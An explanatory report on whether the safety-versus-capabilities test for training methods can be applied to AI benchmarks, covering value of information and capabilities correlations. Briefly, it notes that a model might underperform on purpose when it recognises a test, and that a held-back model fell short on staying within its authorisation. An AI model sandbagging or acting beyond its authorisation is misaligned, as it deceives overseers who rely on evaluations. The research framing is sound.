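# Can the safety-versus-capabilities test for training methods be applied to AI benchmarks?

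## The safety-versus-capabilities test and what it was written for

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or, in the gravest case researchers discuss, people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Much of this research also makes the systems more capable. A model that understands instructions better makes fewer dangerous mistakes in following them, but that understanding also makes it more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Some researchers therefore require safety work to improve safety more than it improves general capabilities, and prefer that it leave general capabilities unchanged. This report calls this requirement the safety-capabilities test.

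The test fits training methods most easily. A training method changes a model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) or its behaviour, so one can compare the model before and after applying the method. But safety researchers also build benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models, and it does not change a model by itself. Whether the test makes sense for benchmarks depends a good deal on how it applies to methods, so that has to come first.

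### From dangerous technologies to research papers

The idea behind the test appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002). He argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, that would put vaccines and antiviral drugs ahead of biological weapons. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, or an advantage if they come from countries one regards as responsible.

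Twenty years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied this to individual research projects in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.) They reasoned that other people will advance AI's general abilities anyway, and that safety researchers can make a difference through differential progress, which means improving safety relative to capabilities by more than the usual trend would have. The distinction is still in use. The stated scope of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is technical work on "making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

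Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean skills that are useful across most tasks. Their examples include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making sequences of decisions in typical environments. They add "typical" because, under the no free lunch theorem, no learning procedure beats any other on average across all mathematically definable tasks. A skill that serves one specialised application, such as climate modelling, does not count as general.

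They argue that a safety researcher should mind if a model also becomes more capable, because greater intelligence has a mixed effect on safety. A more intelligent model can avoid more failures, but it can also do more damage, on its own account or at someone's direction. They borrow an old distinction from moral philosophy between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent may be knowledgeable, quick and rigorous without being honest or kind. A gain in capability therefore cannot simply be counted as a gain or a loss in safety.

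They ask the reader to imagine a graph with a safety metric on one axis and general capabilities on the other. A researcher starting from model A could build model B, which scores higher on the safety metric but is no more capable in general, or model C, which scores higher on both. They call model C's extra capability a capabilities externality, meaning a gain in general capabilities that arises as a side effect of work aimed at safety. The term comes from economics, where an externality is an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it.

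Their example of capabilities research with a safety benefit is pretraining, in which a developer trains a model on a large general body of data before any particular task. Pretraining makes models more accurate, and also more robust and easier to monitor. Their example in the opposite direction is training language models on users' preferences between answers. Developers often describe this as teaching "human values", but users prefer smarter models, so the training can amount to making the model smarter.

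Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty (asserting only what the model internally represents as true). Because raising accuracy advances general capabilities, they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. Particular verdicts are open to dispute. For example, it is unclear how much preference training gives a model new abilities and how much it only makes existing ones easier to use. Such disputes are a reason to measure a method's effects rather than classify it by the name of its research goal.

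### Two measurements and a formula

The practical advice has two steps. Researchers should first measure how far their method improves a safety metric, for example a model's accuracy on inputs that an adversary has tampered with. Then they should measure the method's effect on correlates of general capabilities, meaning scores that tend to rise and fall with general ability. The 2022 paper suggests reward in Atari video games and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With both numbers in hand, researchers can say whether they improved the balance between safety and capabilities. (The paper also has a questionnaire for authors, which covers the same ground in words.)

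Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio" and give no formula, but it is easy enough to supply one. Let M be a model and M′ the same model after the method. Let S be its safety score and C its capability score. The two changes are

dS = S(M′) − S(M)

dC = C(M′) − C(M)

and the test then comes in two strengths:

Strict form: dS > 0, with dC close to 0

Trend form: dS − b × dC > 0

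Here b is the slope of the usual trend, which is the best-fit line when the safety scores of many ordinary models are plotted against their capability scores. It is the number of safety points that usually come with one additional capability point. The trend form takes the method's safety gain and subtracts what its capability gain would have brought anyway.

A difference works better than a ratio because dS/dC is undefined when dC is zero, which is the case the strict form favours. The slope also serves as a conversion rate between safety and capability scores. Comparing dS with dC directly, as "improve safety more than capabilities" seems to suggest, would treat six points on a test of refusing harmful requests as equivalent to six points on an arithmetic test, though the two tests measure different things.

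In an invented example, b = 0.5, so ordinary models gain half a safety point for every capability point. A developer tries a new method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests and finds dS = 6 and dC = 0. The remainder is 6 − 0.5 × 0 = 6, and the method passes in both forms. The developer then trains the original model for longer on more data instead, and finds dS = 6 and dC = 12. The remainder is 6 − 0.5 × 12 = 0. Both methods raise the safety score by 6 points, but only the refusal training beats the trend, because the longer training's safety gain is no more than would be expected from its capability gain.

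There is a large middle ground between these, where the two forms give different results. A method with dS = 6 and dC = 4 leaves a remainder of 4, which satisfies the trend form but fails the strict one. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving the balance as the basic aim and suggest avoiding externalities altogether as the more cautious policy, so either form could be the test they intended.

Unlike the strict form, the trend form can pass a method that makes a model less safe. Suppose a method makes a model worse all round, with dS = −1 and dC = −4. The remainder is −1 + 2 = 1, so the method passes. Requiring dS > 0 as well would fix this, but a method could still earn credit by making the model less capable, and some real methods do reduce capability. Machine unlearning, which deliberately suppresses what a model can do in a hazardous domain, is one. It makes models safer but sacrifices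 some beneficial uses of the suppressed abilities, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). How much of that loss would appear in dC depends on whether the capability score covers any of the suppressed domain. A large loss of general ability would be a poor trade-off in any case. Hendrycks and Mazeika want research to reduce the loss of capability that safety features cause, because future developers will weigh each feature's benefits against its drawbacks.

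### Anomaly detection, a measured case

The paper's own worked example is anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. It matters for safety because a system that recognises an unfamiliar situation can stop or call for a human. A detector gives each input a score for strangeness, and the usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies the detector catches against the share of normal inputs it flags by mistake, as the alarm threshold changes. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen normal input. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

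Hendrycks and Mazeika plot this figure against ImageNet accuracy for a range of image classifiers. The two rise together among ordinary classifiers, so a researcher can improve anomaly detection just by building a better classifier. In their terms, such a model is no safer than it would have been by default. But the trend line reaches only about 88% AUROC at perfect accuracy. If the trend holds that far, a perfect classifier would still rank a normal image as stranger than an anomalous one in roughly 12 of every 100 pairs. Doing better than that would take a method that improves anomaly detection at a given level of accuracy.

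Methods above the line do exist. Many of them leave the classifier unchanged and extract a better strangeness score from what it already computes, so dC is zero by construction. These are the clearest examples of the strict form. The 88% is an extrapolation, and the linear trend across ordinary models might not hold near the top, but the argument requires only that some methods raise AUROC by more than their effect on accuracy predicts. How well the lesson applies to other safety goals is less certain, since few of them have such a convenient pair of measures.

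Researchers now commonly take both measurements for language models, using newer benchmarks. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a small specialised dataset), reports results on three benchmarks of harmful compliance and on tests of retained ability, including mathematical word problems. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a safety patch for fine-tuned models, uses fifteen public benchmarks and measures general knowledge and reasoning separately from safety to catch "capability side effects". These checks on retained ability guard against a loss of capability, whereas *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* warned of capability rising unnoticed under the name of safety. The same dC can be used to check for either change, but a paper that reports "no loss of capability" has not shown that there was no gain.

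The other number, dS, can also be unreliable. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can appear to make a model safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and the evaluator. This is partly because a model fine-tuned to give yes-or-no answers may lose the ability to write coherent prose, and its replies to a standard safety benchmark then mean little. If the sign of dS can change with the benchmark or evaluator, a single pass or fail on the test deserves limited trust.

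### Objections to the test itself

Some researchers reject the demand even for methods. They argue that certain safety problems will appear only in more capable systems, so safety research must help to build those systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of important and neglected problems can be studied without advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field and use the results when they come. This reply is good as long as such problems remain, but it is weaker against someone who thinks the most important problems can't be studied until more capable systems exist.

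*R²AI* (2025) describes a different norm, Shanghai AI Lab's 2024 "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should rise together along a diagonal. If both scores are on a common scale, a step of dS = 6 and dC = 6 stays on that diagonal. This step fails the strict form of the safety-capabilities test. Under the trend form, it passes with a remainder of 3 if b is 0.5, but has a remainder of 0 if b is 1. The diagonal is a rule for AI development as a whole, so it does not strictly contradict a rule for individual research projects, but someone who held it would object much less to a capabilities externality.

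### The question for benchmarks

All of this assumes that there is a model before and a model after, and that we have the scores S and C, which come mostly from benchmarks. ImageNet accuracy and the refusal rate on a fixed list of harmful requests are both benchmark results. Benchmarks are one kind of evaluation, a broader term for any procedure for finding out what a model can do or tends to do. An expert who spends a week trying to talk a model into giving dangerous advice is evaluating it without a benchmark.

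Running a model M on a benchmark and recording its score doesn't change the model. M′ has the same parameters and behaviour as M, so dS = 0 and dC = 0. Read literally, the test therefore fails every benchmark for lack of a safety gain, including the benchmarks used to measure dS and dC. Nobody is likely to accept that as a judgment of benchmarks' worth. The problem affects a large part of the field, since much of AI safety research consists of evaluating risks, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, and that includes testing models for dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves credit good benchmarks with spurring large research efforts, but comparing M with M′ can't capture that effect. If the test is to apply to benchmarks, dS and dC must be interpreted differently.

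## First view: the test cannot be applied to measurement

The simplest response to these zeros is to accept them. On this view, the safety-capabilities test is a rule about changing models, and it can't be applied to a benchmark because a benchmark doesn't change a model, just as a bathroom scale doesn't change the weight of the person standing on it. Someone who holds this view can still think some benchmarks are much better than others, but would judge them in some other way.

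The view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the test is undefined for benchmarks, however people use them. In the weak version, a benchmark can affect capabilities through the people who use it, but the effect is too small to matter. The strong version depends on what the test means, while evidence could overturn the weak one.

### Zero over zero

Suppose a researcher builds two benchmarks of whether a model knows how to make dangerous pathogens. Virologists have checked every question in the first, but a third of the listed answers in the second are wrong. For both benchmarks, dS and dC are zero, so the ratio dS/dC is 0/0, which is undefined. The trend form gives 0 − b × 0 = 0 for both, the same result as for no benchmark at all, so neither form can be used to tell a good benchmark from a bad one.

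This strong version is a deduction from the wording of the test, not a quotation from any researcher. Both steps that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend concern what a researcher's "method" does to a set of scores. An opponent could object that the second step asks whether the method "can be used to increase general capabilities", which might seem to cover use by other people. But they say to answer that question by measuring the method's impact on correlates of general capabilities, and for a benchmark that impact is again zero. They might not welcome the deduction, since elsewhere in the paper they call second-order effects integral to reducing risk, but it seems right as a claim about the procedure they wrote down.

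### What a method has and a benchmark lacks

Someone could try to repair the test by using dS and dC to stand for changes in the world after a benchmark appears. A defender of the first view can reply that dS and dC are meaningful for a training method because of three features that benchmarks lack.

The first is an untreated model. A developer can keep a copy of M, apply the method to another copy and compare them. For a benchmark, the comparison would be between a world where it was published and one where it wasn't, and we only see one of these. Zhang and Esposito (2026) had this problem on a small scale in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a study of an AI agent that conducts live job interviews. They had 2,611 scored recordings, a log of changes to the agent and a count of support tickets. After correcting for how strict each reviewer was, they found that the agent's reliability rose by 0.53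 standard deviations between March and August 2026. They could not say how much of this the evaluations had caused, because the firm had no agent that went unevaluated. The effect of a public benchmark is much harder to isolate, because hundreds of teams may consult it.

Developers also know how much of a training method they have applied. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests knows how many examples the training used, and can halve the number and try again. The author of a public benchmark does not know whether a given team looked at the results once, ran the benchmark every night for a year or never heard of it.

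Lastly, a training method works in much the same way whoever applies it. Refusal training, for example, should have about the same effect on a given model at a university as at a company. A benchmark score has an effect only through the decisions people make because of it, and those decisions differ. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, policy and industry about how they use benchmarks. Academics generally accepted public benchmarks as measures of research progress. People working on products and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions, and some built their own. A low score could stop a deployment, though a high one did not guarantee that it would go ahead.

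These problems make it hard to measure dS and dC for a benchmark the way one would for a method, but they don't show that dS and dC don't exist. The interviewing firm could have left some of its agents unevaluated, which would have given Zhang and Esposito the comparison they needed. One can also have good reason to believe that an effect exists, and even know its direction, without being able to measure its size.

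### The claim that benchmarks are not the bottleneck

The weak version of this view appears in a 2025 forum discussion. One participant asked why anyone would consider capabilities benchmarks safety work, when a benchmark of machine-learning research seems most useful to someone building an AI to do that research. Someone replied that capabilities progress is not limited by a lack of benchmarks, because developers have enough information about where their models could improve, and one more benchmark is extremely unlikely to make a significant difference. Another participant suggested that the large developers already have plenty of internal benchmarks, so a public one mainly helps everyone else learn what those developers already know.

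The reply offered no measurements, but the reasoning is plausible for a crowded field. If a developer already has forty programming tests and is short of computing power, another test won't help much. The argument is weaker for the first good benchmark of a skill that nobody had measured. Hardy and colleagues observe that the existence of a benchmark can be enough to make a research sub-field grow. The person who wrote the reply argued that building capabilities benchmarks does little harm, but also thought it was probably not the most effective safety work.

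One more benchmark might tell developers almost nothing and still improve safety by informing other people. Paul Christiano, whose organisation then ran a team that evaluated models, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that people who work with language models have a strong intuitive sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders, including policymakers. He also thought that recent progress had come mainly from scale and general efficiency gains, and had not depended much on researchers knowing the models' limitations in detail. This second reason is weaker now that developers also train models on automatically scored tasks.

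Christiano accepted that accurate information could attract investment and that better evaluations could help researchers make faster progress. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration. The balance would be different for a benchmark that did the same harm but had few benefits. Someone who defends the weak version in this way accepts that effects on capabilities count and disputes only their size.

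### The value of information

If the safety-capabilities test doesn't apply, people who hold the first view need something else to tell good benchmarks from bad ones. The natural candidate is the value of information, meaning how much a decision improves because somebody knows a result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. The same thing can be put in terms of payoffs:

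value of information = expected payoff when choosing after seeing the result − expected payoff when choosing without it

In an invented example, a developer has finished a model and thinks there is a 10% chance that it could give serious help with cyberattacks. Releasing a safe model is worth 20 units, releasing a dangerous one is worth −100, and holding the model back is worth 0. Without further information, releasing the model has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. This is better than 0, so the developer releases it.

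Now suppose there is an evaluation that raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and, by mistake, for 10% of safe ones. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model is dangerous | 8% | 2% |
| Model is safe | 9% | 81% |

Releasing the model after an alarm would contribute 0.08 × (−100) + 0.09 × 20 = −6.2 to the expected payoff, so the developer does better to hold it back and get 0. Releasing it when there is no alarm contributes 0.02 × (−100) + 0.81 × 20 = 14.2. The expected payoff is therefore 14.2 with the evaluation and 8 without it, so the value of the information is 6.2.

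A perfect evaluation would let the developer release every safe model and no unsafe ones. The expected payoff would be 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the evaluation would be worth 10. No evaluation of this model can be worth more than 10. According to a decision-analysis lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, one can reject any test that costs more than perfect information would be worth.

Unlike the ratio, this calculation separates good benchmarks from bad ones. Suppose a worse evaluation catches only half of the dangerous models and raises an alarm for 30% of the safe ones. An alarm then increases the chance of danger from 10% to about 16%. But with these payoffs the developer does better to release until the chance reaches about 17%, so it releases with or without an alarm. The evaluation therefore has zero value to the developer, even though its result is informative.

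An evaluation's value is also zero if the developer has already decided to release whatever the result. Zhang and Esposito prove the general point for a firm that repairs a deployed agent. They show that if the firm cannot adjust its repairs to what an evaluation finds, the evaluation has zero value before subtracting its cost and negative value afterward. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, David Manheim makes the same point about AI evaluations in general, and he thinks they need a clear framework for what firms should do with the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before starting to build it.

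The value of an evaluation depends on whose payoffs we count. Suppose a dangerous release still does 100 units of harm to society, but the developer bears only 15 of them. After an alarm, release is worth 0.08 × (−15) + 0.09 × 20 = 0.6 to the developer, so it releases anyway. The evaluation has no value for the developer, although everyone else would have been better off if the developer had acted on the alarm.

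### Real decisions and what evaluations can tell people

Evaluations are meant to inform several kinds of decisions. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* lists decisions about training, deployment and security, and says that evaluations will be critical for keeping policymakers informed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies and governments already rely partly on evaluations of harmful capabilities when making highly consequential release decisions.

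OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. Jain added that it did better than earlier models on "laziness", a tendency to give up on difficult tasks. The statement named no benchmark, but OpenAI must have had some way to compare its models on both counts.

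The quality of the information is a separate question. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability, because a model that completes a task has at least the ability to do it. With enough effort, evaluations might also show whether people could misuse an existing model, if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding what it can do. But evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, reliably forecast what future models will do or robustly assess the risk that a model acts on dangerous aims of its own. A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested.

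They illustrate that a benchmark score doesn't set an upper bound on a model's ability with a benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit security flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

In the release example, this would mean a lower detection rate. If the evaluation caught 20% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and still flagged 10% of safe ones, its value would fall from 6.2 to 0.2. The developer would not know the true detection rate and might continue to value the evaluation at 6.2.

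Some critics doubt that the people in charge would act even on good information. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026), an essay by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, says that no external evaluation has ever led to a model being blocked or postponed, as far as its author knows. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision doesn't refute this, because OpenAI gave its own judgement as the reason. Commenters on Guthmann's *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (2026) were also sceptical, and one expected people with power to keep ignoring benchmarks that demonstrate new dangers. A reply to the ControlAI essay, however, pointed out that lawmakers can more easily require evaluations if competent evaluators already exist. By that argument, an evaluation that changes nothing today could still have value if a future law makes decisions depend on it.

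### The benchmark that a developer pays for

The main objection to the first view is that it exempts too much. Suppose a developer pays a contractor to write 2,000 hard programming problems, keeps them private, and uses the scores each week to decide which version of its training procedure to continue with. Everyone involved expects this to make future models more capable. But running a model on the problems doesn't change the model, so the first view exempts the contractor's work just as it exempts a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. The case is realistic, since Manheim notes that developers use some benchmarks for hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a model and keeping the changes that raise its score.

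A defender of this view can reply that work can still be judged in other ways when this test doesn't apply. We can check the contract to see who is paying, who will see the scores and what the scores are for. If a contractor knows that the scores will guide training, it is no excuse that the benchmark doesn't itself change the parameters, and we can see this without calculating dC.

This reply works well for the contractor because the terms are in writing before the benchmark has had any effect. Reading contracts also reveals problems that the safety-capabilities test was not meant to detect. For instance, the ControlAI essay complains that outside evaluators depend on developers for access to their models. This dependence would be visible in an access agreement, but not in any change to S or C.

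The contract worries someone who cares about differential progress because the problems will probably make models more capable without making them correspondingly safer, not because there is anything wrong with writing programming problems for money. Judging the intent therefore requires a rough forecast of the effect on capabilities. The strong version is still right that nobody can calculate this forecast by comparing M with M′, but it doesn't follow that people who build benchmarks need not think about capabilities.

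Intent is also a poor guide when a benchmark has several uses. *From More to Better* (2026) distinguishes evaluations that help developers find and fix a weakness, such as a coding agent's trouble with a debugging task, from those that can block a launch. A company might use the same results for both purposes. And if the benchmark is public, its author may have no contract with most of its users.

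The value of information doesn't solve this problem either. The weekly programming scores are very valuable to the developer because they improve its decisions about training. If we count only safety decisions, such as whether to release a model, the programming benchmark is worth zero, the same as a useless one. Its value before subtracting its cost can't be negative, because a decision-maker who uses information optimally can always ignore it.

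Manheim offers a partial remedy. He points out that evaluations used to build a model are no good for demonstrating its capabilities, because the developer has trained the model for the test. Using a benchmark to guide training therefore makes it less valuable for a later release decision, which gives people who hold the first view a reason not to use the same benchmark for both. But if they also want to count faster capabilities progress as a harm, they have to subtract from the benchmark's value according to how the developer uses the scores, and this brings back the effect on capabilities that they had set aside.

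## Second view: the test applies to what a benchmark measures

The first view exempts even the contractor's programming problems. Under the second view, the test is whether generally more capable models score higher on a benchmark. If they do, a developer could train a larger model, get a higher score and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give that name to claims of this kind and measure how susceptible a benchmark is to them. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who wrote the original test, also worked on the paper.

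Under this view, we compare many finished models with each other, rather than one model before and after applying a method. We use the same graph of safety scores against capability scores that gave us the slope b, but now we measure how closely the models follow the trend line. This gives the benchmark a single number, the capabilities correlation, instead of a dS and a dC. The benchmark does well if that number is low.

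### Benchmarks as goals

Ren and colleagues say benchmarks have two purposes. They provide diagnostic information about models, which can guide policy, and they set up an implicit competition between model developers. The second view rests on the competition. A team that wants to top a leaderboard will probably take the easiest route. If making models larger is enough to raise their scores, the leaderboard rewards something developers do anyway. If it isn't, the team has to make differential progress.

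Ren and colleagues also want safety research to prioritise metrics that do not correlate highly with scale. Computing power keeps getting more plentiful, so if a benchmark captures a safety property well and its scores rise with scale, later models will probably have more of that property even if no safety researcher works on it. The recommendation is for the long run, and someone who has to deploy a model this year may still need the problem fixed now.

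### From a table of scores to one correlation

The calculation starts with a table in which each row is a model and each column a capabilities benchmark. Ren and colleagues used twelve, including tests of school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate the rest.

They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The list of weights is the first principal component, PC₁. If B is the rescaled table, then

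capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

The model's overall score is the sum of its twelve rescaled benchmark scores, each multiplied by that benchmark's weight. Ren and colleagues calculated these scores separately for 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 26 chat models, which developers have also trained to follow instructions. The first component captured 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models, so one number summarises most of the differences in the table. The chat models' scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen1.5. These scores only compare models within the set.

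The last step is to run the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks, with rank 1 for the lowest score:

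| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Benchmark A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Benchmark B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

For benchmark A, only models 3 and 4 have changed places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For benchmark B, the sum is 4 + 9 + 4 + 0 + 9 = 26, and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A developer with a more capable model can usually expect a better score on A. On B, the most capable model comes second from last, so building a bigger model is a poor way to get the top score.

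### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. They call anything below 40% low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing. Among chat models, the capabilities benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. These comparisons make it reasonable to call 70% or 80% high, but they don't show why the cutoff for low should be 40% in particular.

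These are some of their figures for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another anonymous model | 62.1% |
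| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

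Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capabilities. Many also correlated with training compute, which bears more directly on the worry about scaling. The correlation with compute was 79.8% for MT-Bench and 83.1% for TruthfulQA.

The name of a research area was a poor guide to how strongly its benchmarks correlated with capabilities. For several areas, Ren and colleagues set out the usual arguments for and against the area being distinct from capabilities, then measured the correlations. The results differed widely within adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes. The correlation was 81.5% for ANLI, a set of language problems that people wrote to fool earlier models, but −28.4% for resistance to strings of text that an algorithm optimises to break a model's refusals.

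Whether a benchmark passes the test may depend on how answers are scored and which models are tested. When chat models answered the TruthfulQA questions in their own words, a score for truthfulness alone had a correlation of 32.8%, because a model can earn it by declining to comment. When answers also had to be informative, the correlation was 72.9%. Among base models, truthfulness alone had the higher correlation, at 74.7%, compared with 49.6% for the combined score. Only the first of these four figures is below the 40% line, though all four come from the same questions.

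The correlations are also statistically uncertain. If we treat the 26 chat models as a random sample, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to almost 70%. They aren't a random sample, since eight of them are different sizes of Qwen1.5. This uncertainty matters little for the figures near 80%, but two benchmarks measured at 33% and 46% may have the same true correlation.

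### Later models

All of these figures describe models available by 2024. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It measured capability more simply, as the average of standardised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In R-Judge, one of their four benchmarks, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. The official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of the records it flags that are actually unsafe. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of harmless records the model recognises as harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16. As with TruthfulQA, the scoring rule matters as much as the questions.

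The choice of models mattered too. On the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, compared with 0.16 on 20 models. They also found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the correlation went from −0.64 on seven models to 0.02 on 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A capabilities correlation from a handful of models is therefore weak evidence.

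*PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, not just their order. It measures capability by models' ratings on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues had analysed that leaderboard as an alignment benchmark and concluded that it largely measured capabilities. They had also found that GPQA, which some researchers use to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, was in practice a capabilities benchmark. The later papers use both as measures of capability.

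Neither paper repeats the 2024 calculation or tests its safety benchmarks on models released in 2026. Together they make it more likely that some safety benchmarks still vary independently of capability, but they don't show whether TruthfulQA or MT-Bench would get the same figure today. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring again as training techniques change. They think ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models, before it became largely indistinguishable from overall performance.

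### The SafeBench rule

The Center for AI Safety made a version of this view a condition of entry for SafeBench, a competition that ran from March 2024 to February 2025 and offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. The center wrote in its announcement that "benchmarks must clearly delineate safety and capabilities". It said it wanted to encourage progress in safety without also encouraging general advances in capabilities.

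The judges considered how clearly an entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy its measurements were to evaluate, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the 2025 Center for AI Safety newsletter that announced the winners. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a third-party list of prizes, adds that entries should be fine-grained, suitably difficult and come with code. None of these descriptions mentions a maximum correlation.

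"Delineate" is also a weaker requirement than "decorrelate". A benchmark can separate safety from capabilities by scoring each one, as the prize-winning AgentDojo does with an agent's security and its usefulness, even if the two scores rise together. The second criterion, whether progress would be beneficial, requires a judgement about consequences, which a correlation can't provide. The rule shows that at least one funder thought some form of the test should apply to benchmarks, but it isn't independent support for the correlation measure, because Hendrycks was one of the judges and the same organisation led the work on *Safetywashing*.

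### Comparing models and comparing methods

A benchmark can have a very high capabilities correlation and still be a good way to measure a safety method. The clearest case comes from Ren and colleagues' own work on calibration. They looked at the Brier score, a common measure of it, where lower is better. For a model's chosen answers, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

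The calibration error is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence. The refinement is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model is right at a given level of confidence.

Suppose one model is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is 0, but the first has a Brier score of 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second has 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second gets the better (lower) score only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, and 20.1% between accuracy and performance on the root of the calibration error alone.

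Suppose a single model is right 70% of the time but always reports 90% confidence. Its Brier score is (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.21 = 0.25. A method that lowers its confidence to 70% without changing its answers lowers the score to 0.21. Accuracy hasn't changed, so dC is zero if accuracy is the capability score, and the method passes even the strict form of the safety-capabilities test. The second view would reject the Brier score even though it detects this improvement. Ren and colleagues agree that the Brier score may isolate calibration when people compare techniques on one model, but they object to using it across models.

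The same tension appears in anomaly detection. Scores on an anomaly detection benchmark could easily correlate strongly with capabilities, even though some methods improve detection without changing the classifier.

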